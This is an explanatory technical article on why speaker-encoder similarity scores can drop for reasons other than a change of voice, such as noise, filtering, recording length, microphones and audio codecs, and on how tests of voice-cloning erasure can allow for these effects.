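# Why speaker-similarity scores can fall while a voice stays recognisable, and how tests of voice erasure can allow for it

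## What a speaker-similarity score measures and why it can fall

Voice cloning produces artificial speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of them. Current systems need only a few seconds of audio, even for people whose voices were not in the training data. Because cloned voices can be used for fraud and impersonation, some researchers now work on voice erasure, which means changing a synthesizer, either in its weights or while it runs, so that it no longer reproduces a given person's voice but still reproduces everyone else's.

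To test whether an erasure has worked, someone has to compare the synthesizer's output with the person's voice. Human listeners are slow and expensive, so most tests use a speaker encoder, a neural network that turns a recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings should be close for recordings of the same speaker and distant for recordings of different speakers. The similarity score, which papers often write as SIM, measures how close two embeddings are. A successful erasure should lower the score, but a noisy microphone can lower it too, and the cause can't be identified from the score alone.

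### From a prompt to a copied voice

A voice-cloning synthesizer takes two inputs, a text to speak and a prompt, which is a short recording of the voice to imitate. In some systems, a speaker encoder compresses the prompt into a vector, and the synthesizer generates speech from the text and the vector. YourTTS, the system used in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations* (Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek, 2025), works this way. The synthesizer is trained on many sentences from many speakers (1,062 in the paper's Czech data), with each sentence paired with the vector of its own recording. After training, a vector from a new speaker produces a new voice.

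*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests voice erasure on VoiceBox, a synthesizer that does not use the separate vector. VoiceBox is trained to fill in a hidden stretch of a recording from the text and the audio on either side. To clone a voice, the user supplies three seconds of speech, the prompt, as the surrounding audio, and VoiceBox fills the gap with the new sentence. The network starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a spectrogram (a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment), which another network, the vocoder, turns into sound. Without a prompt, VoiceBox still produces speech, in a voice that varies with the initial noise.

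Neither design keeps a separate file on each person that an engineer could delete. The ability to copy a voice is general, so an erasure method has to make an exception to it. Testers use the encoder to check from the outputs whether that exception holds.

### An encoder learns to tell people apart

Speaker encoders were developed for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings are of the same person. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, describe the usual ways of building these encoders and compare them on equal terms, with 5,994 training speakers each time. An encoder takes a recording of any length and outputs a vector of fixed length, 192 numbers in most of their models.

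Some training methods treat the task as classification. They give each training speaker a "centre", a direction in the vector space, and train the network to move each recording's vector towards its speaker's centre. Often the vector must also be closer to that centre than to any other by a set margin. After training, the centres are no longer needed, but the network remains useful because its vectors also separate people who were not in the training set. Other methods compare recordings directly, without centres. They hold out one of a speaker's recordings, average the vectors of the others into a reference, and train the network to place the held-out recording closest to its own speaker's reference.

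Both kinds of training shape the angles between vectors, and so the standard score is the cosine of the angle:

SIM(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

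A toy encoder might give three numbers per recording, where the first two depend on the speaker and the third on the microphone. A clean recording of Anna gives (3, 4, 0), a vector of length 5. A recording of Anna on a bad microphone gives (3, 4, 5), which has length √50, or about 7.07. The dot product of the two vectors is 9 + 16 + 0 = 25, so the score is 25 / (5 × 7.07) = 0.71. A recording of Beth on the good microphone gives (7, 1, 0), which also has length √50. Its dot product with Anna's clean recording is 21 + 4 + 0 = 25, so the score is again 0.71.

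So a change of microphone can lower the score exactly as much as a change of person. Removing the third number would solve this in the toy case, but real embeddings have hundreds of unlabelled entries.

Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, tried to predict eleven measurable features of a recording from its embedding, using several widely used encoders. The embeddings predicted average pitch and features of voice quality well, but predicted speaking rate, the length of voiced sounds, and variation in pitch and loudness poorly. This fits the training, since an encoder trained only to tell speakers apart needs no more features than that task requires. The embeddings did, however, carry information about the length of the file, which is unrelated to who is speaking. A similarity score is thus largely a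 comparison of timbre and pitch range, though it can also reflect irrelevant properties of the recording.

### The equal error rate, forwards and backwards

*Anonymizing Speech* (2023) notes that two recordings of one person almost never produce identical vectors. A verifier therefore accepts a pair as one speaker only if its similarity score is above a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates are equal. If 3 of 100 same-speaker pairs score below a threshold and 3 of 100 different-speaker pairs score above it, the EER is 3%. A lower EER means a more accurate verifier.

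People who build synthesizers use the same calculation with different sets of recordings, and for them the opposite end of the scale is the good one. They score genuine recordings of a person against each other, score clones against genuine recordings, and look for the threshold that best splits the two sets of scores. Carbonneau and colleagues explain that at 0% some threshold separates clones from originals perfectly, so the clones differ from the originals in some way, and that at 50% the encoder's scores separate them no better than chance, which is what a cloner wants.

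In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia and colleagues (2018) enrolled ten real speakers in a verifier together with synthetic versions of the same ten, as if they were twenty different people. The verifier distinguished the twenty with an EER of 2.86%. The clones still resembled their targets, with similarity above 0.6, but they resembled other synthetic speech in the same voice more, with similarity above 0.7. The synthetic recordings had something in common that the real ones lacked. It may have been a consistent mistake in the voice or a trace the synthesizer left on everything it produced, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

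In a test of voice erasure, an EER near 0% is again the desired result, because the output should be separable from the person. But separability is weak evidence of erasure. Carbonneau and colleagues also got EERs of 10% or less when they compared a person's clean recordings with the same recordings under white noise as strong as the speech.

### Good verifiers and human ears

Researchers now routinely judge synthetic speech with encoders taken from speaker-verification systems. *The False Resonance* (2026) describes the encoder WavLM-TDNN as still the standard for speaker similarity in speech generation, and *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) evaluates its cloned voices with three encoders and sixteen listeners. This practice depends on the assumption that an encoder good at distinguishing speakers also rates voice similarity roughly as human listeners do.

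Chen and colleagues tested the assumption and found little support for it. They trained encoders under 35 conditions and compared the scores with listeners' ratings of 16,905 pairs of recordings, each pair from two different speakers. They measured each encoder's agreement with listeners as a rank correlation, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.50. The rank correlation between this agreement and the encoder's EER was +0.07, close to zero. The training recipe mattered much more. In all five model families, encoders trained with a classification loss called AM-Softmax agreed least with listeners. Microsoft used this loss to fine-tune wavlm-base-plus-sv, an encoder discussed below. A few months earlier, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) had compared more than 40 speech models with listeners' ratings in *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*

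The scores are still useful, because these encoders are good at telling whether two recordings share a speaker. Chen and colleagues left out same-speaker pairs because sharing a speaker already predicts the ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.715 over all pairs). The scores are weaker at measuring how alike two different speakers sound. If one erasure method leaves a score of 0.2 and another leaves 0.3, both well within the range for different speakers, the scores do not show that the 0.2 voice sounds less like the original person.

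### How low is low?

Whether a speaker-similarity score of 0.63 is high or low depends on how the same encoder scores real recordings. Two recordings of one person give the same-speaker ceiling, and recordings of two different people give the different-speaker floor.

Kim and colleagues tested their encoder, WavLM-TDCNN, on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. They scored 100 random pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 100 from different speakers. The same-speaker pairs had a mean similarity score of 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. The different-speaker pairs had a mean of 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17.

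Genuine same-speaker pairs typically score well below 1 on this encoder, so a clone at 0.65 matches the speaker about as well as a second genuine recording would. The ranges run from the lower to the upper quartile, so a quarter of the genuine pairs scored below 0.57, with no erasure or synthesizer involved. The sample was only a hundred pairs of clean audiobook speech, and there is no reason to expect telephone calls to fall in the same ranges.

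The scale of the scores depends on the encoder. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, tested erasure on another synthesizer, StyleTTS2, and scored it with wavlm-base-plus-sv, an encoder from the same WavLM family as the one Kim and colleagues used. Ordinary clones scored about 0.88 against their prompts. When the experimenters swapped the prompt for a recording of somebody else, so that the output was a clone of the wrong person, it still scored about 0.63 against the original prompt.

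A score of 0.63 is therefore close to the average for two recordings of the same person on one encoder, but typical of recordings of two different people on the other.

| Test | Encoder | Same voice | Different voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, real recordings | WavLM-TDCNN | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, clones against prompts | wavlm-base-plus-sv | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Kunešová and colleagues, real recordings | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.72 | 0.19 |

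(Kunešová and colleagues report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity; the table converts it.)

Two different speakers can have a cosine similarity well above 0 if the encoder's embeddings all share a common component. For example, the toy voices (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0) are at right angles, so they score 0. Adding a shared component of 5 in the last place raises the score to 25/50 = 0.5, although the difference between the voices has not changed. Some researchers, but not all, remove this kind of component by subtracting the average embedding before scoring. Kunešová and colleagues scored one set of recordings with four encoders and found average distances between a speaker and the other speakers that ranged from 0.35 to 0.85. They warn that figures from different encoders cannot be compared.

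Thresholds don't transfer reliably between encoders or datasets either. The example code in Microsoft's *WavLM-Base-Plus for Speaker Verification*, the documentation page for wavlm-base-plus-sv, treats two speakers as different if their similarity score is below 0.86, and a comment on the same line reads "the optimal threshold is dataset-dependent". A drop of 0.25 is as large as the whole gap between a good clone and the wrong person on that encoder, but less than half the gap between ceiling and floor on the encoder of Kim and colleagues.

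### Four reasons for a fallen score

A speaker-similarity score can fall because the voice has changed, which is what voice erasure is meant to achieve. The prompt-swapping comparison is a very clear example. The speech was in a different person's voice, and the score fell from 0.88 to about 0.63. The quality of the speech remained high, as a speech recogniser still got fewer than 3% of the words wrong and an automatic estimate of naturalness stayed at 4.29 out of 5.

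The score can also fall because a nuisance factor moved the embedding while the voice stayed the same. A nuisance factor is anything other than the speaker's identity that changes the score, such as Anna's bad microphone. A simple filter that changes the balance of high and low frequencies can do this, although Carbonneau and colleagues point out that people still hear the same speaker. Developers of synthesizers already allow for one such factor. *DiTTo-TTS* (2024) follows a convention from VoiceBox and reports two scores. SIM-o compares the output with the original recording, and SIM-r compares it with that recording after it has passed through the system's own autoencoder and vocoder, so that both sides have had similar processing. An erasure that made the output for the forget speaker (the person whose voice the model should no longer produce) a little muffled or noisy would also lower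 the score, yet leave the person perfectly recognisable.

The score can also fall because the speech broke down. One of the methods that Kim and colleagues tried for comparison brought the score for forget speakers down to 0.179, close to the level of strangers, but got 47.2% of the words wrong. They concluded that the model had learned to return noise, which doesn't resemble any speaker. On the other encoder, the strongest method of Lertpetchpun and colleagues reached 0.48 for a single speaker, well below the 0.63 of a wrong person, and its word errors and naturalness also got worse. When an output scores lower than a stranger's voice, something besides the identity has probably gone wrong, so the lower score is not evidence of more thorough erasure.

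Finally, the score may fall because the audio is unlike anything in the encoder's training data. This overlaps with the nuisance factors, but the effect can be more serious. Under moderate noise, an encoder may still score two recordings of Anna as more similar than a recording of Anna and one of Beth, though all the scores are lower. With a kind of audio that was missing from its training, even that ranking may be unreliable.

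The Czech experiment appears to contain such a case. On one of the four encoders, clones from three systems lay at an average distance of 0.65 to 0.68 from the people they imitated, while a real recording of a different radio guest lay at 0.57 on average. By that measure, the clones were less like their targets than a stranger was. Listeners gave the same systems 41 to 47 points out of 100, on a scale where 50 meant an even chance that the two voices belonged to one person and 25 meant similar voices that did not sound like the same person. ECAPA-TDNN also rated the clones as more similar. It put the best system's clones at 0.52, closer to the target than the most similar of the other speakers, at 0.59.

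An encoder trained only on natural speech might well separate synthetic from natural speech more sharply than it separates speakers, which would produce this pattern. But a difference in recording channel could also have produced it, because the synthesizer was trained on volunteers' home recordings and the target recordings came from radio broadcasts. Resynthesising real recordings of the targets through the same system's vocoder would have shown how much of the distance came from the processing alone.

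## The same recordings with noise, filtering and different lengths

A simpler experiment than the Czech one uses no synthesizer. The experimenter alters real recordings of a person and compares the copies with the originals. Both have the same speaker, so any fall in the score comes from the alteration.

### One speaker on both sides of the test

Carbonneau and colleagues did this with good-quality recordings of 42 people reading English sentences. Eighteen of the speakers came from a collection called ARCTIC and 24 from its companion L2-ARCTIC, whose speakers are non-native and have a variety of accents. The researchers used seven encoders, including wavlm-base-plus-sv, on which Lertpetchpun and colleagues later based their erasure test.

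They measured the EER the way synthesizer developers do, with one group of a speaker's recordings as the genuine speech, but used a second group of the same speaker's recordings in place of the clones. Because both groups come from the same person, a score that measures only identity should give an EER of 50%.

The experimenters first ran two checks. When they split each speaker's files at random, every encoder gave an EER of 50% or 51%, so the procedure did not find differences where there were none. When they compared each speaker with the other speakers, the EER was between 0% and 5% (the 5% was from wavlm-base-plus-sv), so the encoders could tell these people apart.

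The table gives the average EERs, in per cent, for the altered recordings. The correct answer is 50 everywhere.

| Encoder | Short against long | Noise, 20 dB | Noise, 0 dB | Emphasis filter | De-emphasis filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 34 | 34 | 5 | 47 | 38 |
| ResNet-TDNN | 35 | 32 | 4 | 48 | 41 |
| WavLM with ECAPA-TDNN | 32 | 33 | 5 | 45 | 37 |
| WavLM Large with ECAPA-TDNN | 33 | 38 | 10 | 43 | 32 |
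| WavLM with X-vector (wavlm-base-plus-sv) | 39 | 36 | 6 | 48 | 44 |
| X-vector | 30 | 21 | 1 | 47 | 28 |
| GE2E | 34 | 15 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

### Length

For the first column, the experimenters split each speaker's files into a group of shorter files and a group of longer ones, without changing the audio. That alone lowered the EER to between 30% and 39%.

A short recording contains fewer different speech sounds, so its embedding probably depends more on which words the person said. A synthesizer that speaks faster or stops early could get lower similarity scores just because its recordings are shorter. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend having the synthesizer speak the same sentences as the genuine recordings, which keeps the lengths close.

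Error rates are much higher on very short recordings. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 publicly available encoders on 9.15 million pairs of recordings. It reports ordinary EERs, where lower is better. On VoxCeleb, a collection of mostly English media speech, the average EER was 31.2% for half-second recordings and 4.7% for three-second ones. On CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection, it was 36.1% at half a second and still 15.6% at three seconds.

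The VoiceBox erasure experiments used three-second prompts. That may be long enough for clean audiobooks, but the CN-Celeb figure suggests that on harder material a fair number of genuine three-second recordings would score like a stranger's.

### Noise

Carbonneau and colleagues next added white noise, a hiss with equal power at every frequency. They set its level by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the speech divided by the power of the noise. The speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise at 40 dB, 100 times at 20 dB, and the same power at 0 dB.

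Noise had a small effect at 40 dB, where the EER was between 42% and 48%. At 20 dB, which sounds like a hiss behind perfectly clear speech, the EER ranged from 15% to 38%. The EERs of 10% or less were at 0 dB, which the experimenters call an extreme case.

It may seem odd that noise with a hundredth of the power of the speech matters at all. Many encoders work from the logarithm of the power in each frequency band, and on a logarithmic scale the quiet parts count as much as the loud ones. If a band holds speech power S and the noise adds N, the level rises by

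10 log₁₀((S + N) / S) dB

Added noise raises the level by 0.04 dB where the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, by 3 dB where they are equal, and by 20 dB where the speech has a hundredth of the noise's power. Speech has little power at high frequencies and in the gaps between sounds, so a faint hiss can raise the level substantially there while barely changing the vowels.

In voice cloning, the original recording is often noisier than the clone, because people record prompts on consumer equipment and the synthesizer produces cleaner speech. In the 2023 Blizzard Challenge, a competition for speech synthesizers, several entries produced better sound than the recordings used to train them. A clone like this can get a lower similarity score because it is cleaner than the recording it is compared with.

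Other synthesizers copy the noise. *Towards Real-world Environment-aware Zero-shot Text-to-speech Synthesis via Disentangled Audio Infilling* (2026) divides current cloning systems into those that discard the prompt's acoustic surroundings and those that mix them up with the voice. Part of the similarity score for a system of the second kind probably comes from the room sound and hiss that its output shares with the prompt. If an erasure makes the system ignore the prompt, the output loses these too, and the score falls by more than the change of voice would explain.

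### From error rates to scores

Tests of erasure usually report average similarity scores, but Carbonneau and colleagues report only equal error rates (EERs) for this experiment. They write that at low signal-to-noise ratios the encoders classify noisy copies as different identities, but an EER can't show this. A threshold may separate the noisy pairs from the clean pairs perfectly even when both sets score far above pairs from different speakers.

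A rough conversion is possible. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

EER = Φ(−d / 2)

where d is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For WavLM Large with ECAPA-TDNN, the 33% for length gives a distance of about 0.9 standard deviations, the 38% for noise at 20 dB gives 0.6, and the 10% at 0 dB gives 2.6.

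To convert these figures into scores, we need the standard deviation of the curves. The quartiles that Kim and colleagues found for same-speaker pairs on another WavLM encoder (0.57 and 0.76) imply a value of about 0.14. A difference in length would then lower the score by about 0.12, noise at 20 dB by about 0.09, and noise at 0 dB by about 0.36. That last drop, the largest, would take their same-speaker average from 0.66 to about 0.30, still well above the 0.09 average for different speakers.

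This estimate mixes two encoders and two sets of recordings, so it gives an order of magnitude at best. The true drops may well be smaller, because Kim and colleagues drew their pairs from many speakers, and scores within one ARCTIC speaker probably vary less. But the estimate suggests that ordinary noise or a mismatch in length could explain a drop of about a tenth on a good encoder, and that they are unlikely to explain a fall to the level of two different speakers.

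### A filter and its inverse

The last two columns of the table come from a filter that engineers write as

H(z) = 1 − 0.97z⁻¹

The term z⁻¹ stands for a delay of one sample, so the filter takes each sample and subtracts 97% of the previous one. When the sound changes slowly, neighbouring samples are nearly equal and almost cancel. At the bottom of the band, the gain is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03, or about −30 dB. At the top, the samples alternate in sign, so the subtraction becomes an addition and the gain is 1.97, or about +6 dB. In audio with 16,000 samples per second, a tone at 100 Hz, around the pitch of a low male voice, loses 26 dB.

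The emphasis filter makes a voice sound thin and bright. De-emphasis, its inverse, raises the bottom of the band by about 30 dB and lowers the top by about 6 dB, which makes the voice sound dull and boomy.

Emphasis had little effect on six of the seven encoders, which stayed between 43% and 48%. De-emphasis lowered the same six to between 28% and 44%. GE2E fell to 7% with emphasis and 1% with de-emphasis, so on that encoder a change of tone had about as much effect as a change of speaker, which gave 2%.

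The argument depends on people still hearing the same speaker, which Carbonneau and colleagues claim but did not check with a listening test. The claim is plausible for a familiar voice, since people recognise their friends over poor loudspeakers. It is less obvious for a stranger's voice heard in a single sentence, with a 36 dB tilt between the two ends of the band.

### Why one encoder failed

A fixed filter has a simple effect on the logarithm of a spectrum. If X(f, t) is the original sound at frequency f and moment t, and the filter is short compared with the slice of sound under analysis, the filtered power is approximately |H(f)|² × |X(f, t)|². Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

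log |Y(f, t)|² = log |H(f)|² + log |X(f, t)|²

The first term on the right does not depend on t, so it shifts each frequency band by an amount that stays constant throughout the recording. Subtracting each band's average removes this shift.

Suppose a band has levels of 40, 50 and 60 dB at three moments. A filter that removes 26 dB lowers them to 14, 24 and 34. The averages are 50 and 24, and subtracting each from its own set of levels leaves −10, 0 and 10 both times. The network would therefore receive identical input for the original and the filtered sound.

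Engineers call this common step mean normalisation. *Parameterized Channel Normalization for Far-field Deep Speaker Verification* (2021) uses it in its baseline system, on the logarithm of a mel spectrogram (a spectrogram whose frequency bands are spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitches). *Tongji University Team for the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2020* (2020) describes a system that normalises both the mean and the variance of the features. For one of its two sets of features, the system also applies the emphasis filter, with the same value of 0.97, to every recording as a first step.

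The experiment's GE2E encoder is Resemblyzer, an open-source package whose commonly distributed front end has neither safeguard. It adjusts the overall volume, trims long silences and computes a mel spectrogram without taking the logarithm. On this linear scale, de-emphasis multiplies the power at the bottom of the band by about 1,100 and divides the power at the top by about 4. Adjusting the volume cannot undo this because it changes every frequency by the same factor.

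This looks like a good explanation of the 1%. It would also mean that the fault is in one implementation rather than in the GE2E training method, since *An Empirical Study on Text-Independent Speaker Verification based on the GE2E Method* (2020) takes the logarithm. Taking the logarithm still leaves the constant shift in place unless something subtracts it.

But normalisation can't fully explain these results. The WavLM encoders coped with emphasis nearly as well as the others, even though they learn their own features from the waveform and have no log-mel step in which to subtract a band's average. GE2E was also the worst encoder under noise at 20 dB, where the missing logarithm should help, if anything, because adding a little power barely changes a linear spectrum.

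Differences in training may explain both facts. According to *Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood* (2026), the standard way to make an encoder robust is to train it on large, varied collections with added noise and simulated room echoes. Retraining the GE2E network on normalised log features would separate the two causes, but Carbonneau and colleagues did not do this.

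The failure matters in practice because people use this encoder to judge voice clones. Resemblyzer's documentation page, *Analyze and compare voices with deep learning*, lists "voice similarity metric" first among the package's uses. An erasure that only dulled the sound could look excellent by that metric.

### Matching the spectra

Carbonneau and colleagues also tested a repair. They first estimated the average power at each frequency in the genuine recordings, S_rr(f), and in the filtered ones, S_xx(f). The correction they needed was then

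|G(f)|² = S_rr(f) / S_xx(f)

If the filter has cut the power at some frequency to 1/400 of its original level, the ratio there is 400 and the correction restores the missing 26 dB. They approximated this correction curve with a 16-band graphic equaliser, which works like the row of sliders on a stereo, and applied it to the filtered recordings.

The EER returned to 49% or 50% for six of the seven encoders with both filters. Even GE2E's EER rose from 1% back to 50%, which is strong evidence that the tone of the recordings had caused its failure.

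The exception was WavLM Large with ECAPA-TDNN, which ended at 44% after emphasis and 45% after de-emphasis. The emphasis result was barely better than the original 43%. Results varied between speakers with a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points, so an average over 42 speakers should be accurate to within a point or so, and the shortfall is probably real. Sixteen bands can only roughly match a smooth curve, and this encoder may be sensitive to the remaining difference.

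The repair does not help with noise, because an equaliser turns speech and noise up or down together and so leaves their ratio in each band the same. The only step Carbonneau and colleagues suggest for noise is measuring the signal-to-noise ratio of both sets of recordings before interpreting the scores.

A bigger difficulty with using the equaliser to test erasure is that it may make a successful erasure look worse than it is. In the experiment, the two spectra differed only because of the filter, so the correction undid the filter and nothing else. But the average spectrum of a person's speech also depends on the person. If an erasure has worked and the output is in a new voice, S_xx(f) reflects the new voice. Matching it to the forget speaker's spectrum pushes the output back towards the forget speaker, which may raise the score.

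This experiment doesn't show how large that effect is, because Carbonneau and colleagues applied the equaliser only to recordings of the same speaker. A tester could easily measure it by equalising real recordings of other people to the forget speaker's spectrum in the same way and seeing how far the different-speaker floor moves.

### Microphones, rooms and telephones

A digital filter and white noise are simplified versions of what happens to real recordings. The closest real equivalent is one utterance recorded by several microphones. *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection* (2026) examines this case and finds that the embeddings of a single utterance vary so widely across microphones that different speakers overlap heavily. The models it tests detect voice disorders and were not trained to tell speakers apart, so a speaker encoder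 should do better.

More direct evidence comes from a competition in which systems had to pick one person's voice out of a recorded conversation, given a separate sample of that person. *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (2026) describes how the organisers varied the devices used to record the sample and the conversation. Most quality measures were not especially sensitive to a mismatch between the two devices, but speaker similarity was, because it uses the sample as its reference. An erasure test that compares the output with a prompt uses the prompt in the same way, so good intelligibility results do not rule out a channel effect on the similarity score.

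Shangguan and colleagues tested 18 current encoders across recording devices, across distances, with overlapping speakers and with short recordings. The average EER in each of these tests was between 15% and 18%. On ordinary VoxCeleb recordings, the 14 encoders with VoxCeleb in their training data averaged 2.24%. The comparison is loose because, as they warn, their test sets mix several causes. For example, recordings from different devices may also differ in distance or speaking style.

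An encoder that does well in one condition may do badly in another. Two of the encoders share the CAMPPlus design, but one was trained on VoxCeleb2 and the other on a large Chinese collection. In the test of noise and reverberation, the VoxCeleb2 encoder had an EER of 6.5% and the Chinese-trained one 23.5%. In the tests across devices, the Chinese-trained encoder was better, with 14.5% against 17.9%. WavLM-SV, which appears to belong to the same group of Microsoft encoders as wavlm-base-plus-sv, came seventeenth of the 18 encoders overall, with an average EER of 25.16%.

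The noise and reverberation test used recordings from VOiCES. *A study of the robustness of raw waveform based speaker embeddings* (2021) explains that its makers played LibriSpeech audiobooks through loudspeakers in several rooms and re-recorded them with 12 microphones, sometimes with background noise. This is close to the design of Carbonneau and colleagues, but uses real rooms instead of a formula.

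Room echo is harder to correct than filtering. A filter shifts the logarithm of the spectrum by a constant only if the filter's response is short compared with the slice of sound being analysed, which typically lasts 25 milliseconds. Echoes in a room can last for hundreds of milliseconds, so energy from one sound spills into the slices that contain the next. Subtracting an average or applying an equaliser corrects the room's overall effect on tone but doesn't remove this overlap between sounds.

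Another kind of repair adjusts the embeddings. *Unsupervised Cross-device Speaker Diarization And Linking Through Spatiotemporal Structure* (2026) uses device centring as one part of a method for finding the same speaker across rooms. Device centring generally means subtracting each device's average embedding from the embeddings of its recordings. In the toy encoder, where a bad microphone put a 5 in the third place of every vector, this would remove the 5. The average needs recordings of many different people on the device, because an average from only one person would also contain that person's voice.

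The review *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) notes that telephone recordings in the standard benchmarks have 8,000 samples per second, while recordings from other sources have 16,000. Audio with 8,000 samples per second cannot contain any frequency above 4,000 Hz, so an encoder built for the higher rate gets nothing in the upper half of its frequency range. An equaliser cannot restore those frequencies, because it only adjusts the ones that are in the recording. It is fairer to remove everything above 4,000 Hz from both recordings before comparing them.

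*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), another review, reports that a large 2018 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, found that channel and duration both substantially affected speaker verification. That evaluation is older than all the WavLM encoders, so it shows that the problem is long-standing but gives little indication of how large it is now.

Real recordings often have several of these faults at once, and the separate effects need not add up. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared the error under two simultaneous changes with the sum of their separate effects. For noise combined with emotional speech, encoders trained on speakers came within 0.9 percentage points of the sum on average, but individual settings ranged from 5.9 points below it to 13.9 points above. These figures need some caution because Kamel and colleagues could not verify how all of their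 records were produced. Still, because the spread is so wide, a tester whose outputs are both noisy and short should also score genuine recordings that are both noisy and short, rather than add two separate corrections.

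## Speech passed through audio codecs

A codec compresses audio for storage or transmission and then rebuilds an approximation of it. Internet calls and voice messages go through codecs, so a prompt may have lost some detail before a synthesizer receives it. Many synthesizers also contain a codec, whose decoder produces all their output. An equaliser cannot restore the detail a codec removes.

### What a codec throws away

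One second of speech stored as 24,000 16-bit samples takes 384,000 bits. The codecs in this section use at most 24,000 bits per second (24 kbps), and some use less than 1 kbps.

Opus is a conventional codec, meaning that engineers designed its rules by hand. Thakur, Yip and Chng (2025) explain in *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* that it relies on two techniques. The first, linear prediction, estimates each sample from the samples just before it. The codec sends the weights for this estimate and a rough version of the error. The weights mostly describe the resonances of the mouth and throat, so they carry information about who is speaking. The second technique splits the sound into frequency components and rounds their values. At low bitrates, Opus also drops everything above 4 kHz.

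A neural codec learns which information to keep when it compresses sound. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the codec it uses, EnCodec. An encoder network turns each second of sound into 75 vectors. The codec then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of 1,024 vectors. It subtracts that entry from the original vector, looks up the remainder in a second codebook, and repeats the process until it has used eight codebooks. A decoder network turns the chosen entries back into sound.

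The same procedure works on a single number, say 7.3. In a codebook with the entries 0, 5 and 10, the nearest entry is 5, which leaves a remainder of 2.3. In a second codebook with the entries −2, 0 and 2, the nearest entry to that remainder is 2, which leaves 0.3. The decoder adds the entries the codec sends, so it gets 7 from both and 5 from the first alone.

Choosing one of a codebook's 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so EnCodec, with 75 frames per second and eight codebooks, uses 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits per second, 1/64 of the original bit rate. With only two codebooks, it uses 1,500 bits per second and loses the detail that the other six would have encoded.

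### Synthesizers that write in codec tokens

The position of an entry in its codebook is a token, and a network can model a sequence of tokens much like text. To generate raw audio, a network would have to predict one of 65,536 values 24,000 times a second, whereas with EnCodec it predicts one of 1,024 values 600 times a second.

Wang and colleagues built the synthesizer VALL-E on this idea. VALL-E receives the text and the tokens of a three-second prompt. It generates the tokens of the first codebook one after another, then those of the other seven, and passes them all to EnCodec's decoder. *RVCBench* (2026) lists such token models among the main families of current voice-cloning systems, along with hybrids that refine the result by another method.

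Even with perfectly chosen tokens, a codec can only produce sounds that its decoder can make. The decoder therefore leaves similar traces on every voice, and other networks can detect them. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that detectors can learn to treat these traces as a sign of forgery, even though compression doesn't make a real recording fake. Its remedy is to train the detector on compressed copies of both real and fake speech. A speaker encoder that was not trained on codec speech may be just as prone to errors caused by these traces.

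### Verification at different bitrates

Thakur and colleagues measured how much compression harms speaker verification. They compressed and decompressed the VoxCeleb1 recordings with two neural codecs, EnCodec and DAC, and with Opus, then scored pairs of recordings with three existing verifiers, without retraining them. The table gives the EERs in per cent on the standard test list of 37,611 pairs, where lower is better.

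| Codec and bitrate | ECAPA-TDNN | CAM++ | ERes2Net-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| EnCodec, 1.5 kbps | 10.29 | 10.39 | 10.39 |
| EnCodec, 3 kbps | 4.12 | 4.27 | 5.22 |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 2.28 | 2.30 | 2.54 |
| EnCodec, 12 kbps | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 1.51 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.39 |
| Opus, 3 kbps | 11.61 | 10.86 | 12.76 |
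| Opus, 6 kbps | 6.38 | 5.42 | 6.59 |
| Opus, 12 kbps | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Opus, 24 kbps | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.79 |

In the table, CAM++ and ERes2Net-Large have identical results for EnCodec at 1.5 kbps. They also match on a second accuracy measure, so one model's results were probably copied by mistake. The actual Opus bitrates may have been higher than the settings, because Opus officially starts at 6 kbps and its results at 1.5 kbps (not in the table) are almost the same as at 3 kbps.

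EnCodec was clearly better than Opus up to 6 kbps, where Opus loses the upper frequencies. From 12 kbps upwards, Opus was better. At 24 kbps, EnCodec's EER was 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points higher than Opus's, a difference Thakur and colleagues call marginal. With ERes2Net-Large, however, EnCodec raised the EER to about 2.6 times the uncompressed level, compared with 1.4 times for Opus. On a harder list of pairs, the difference at 24 kbps was 1.1 to 1.6 points.

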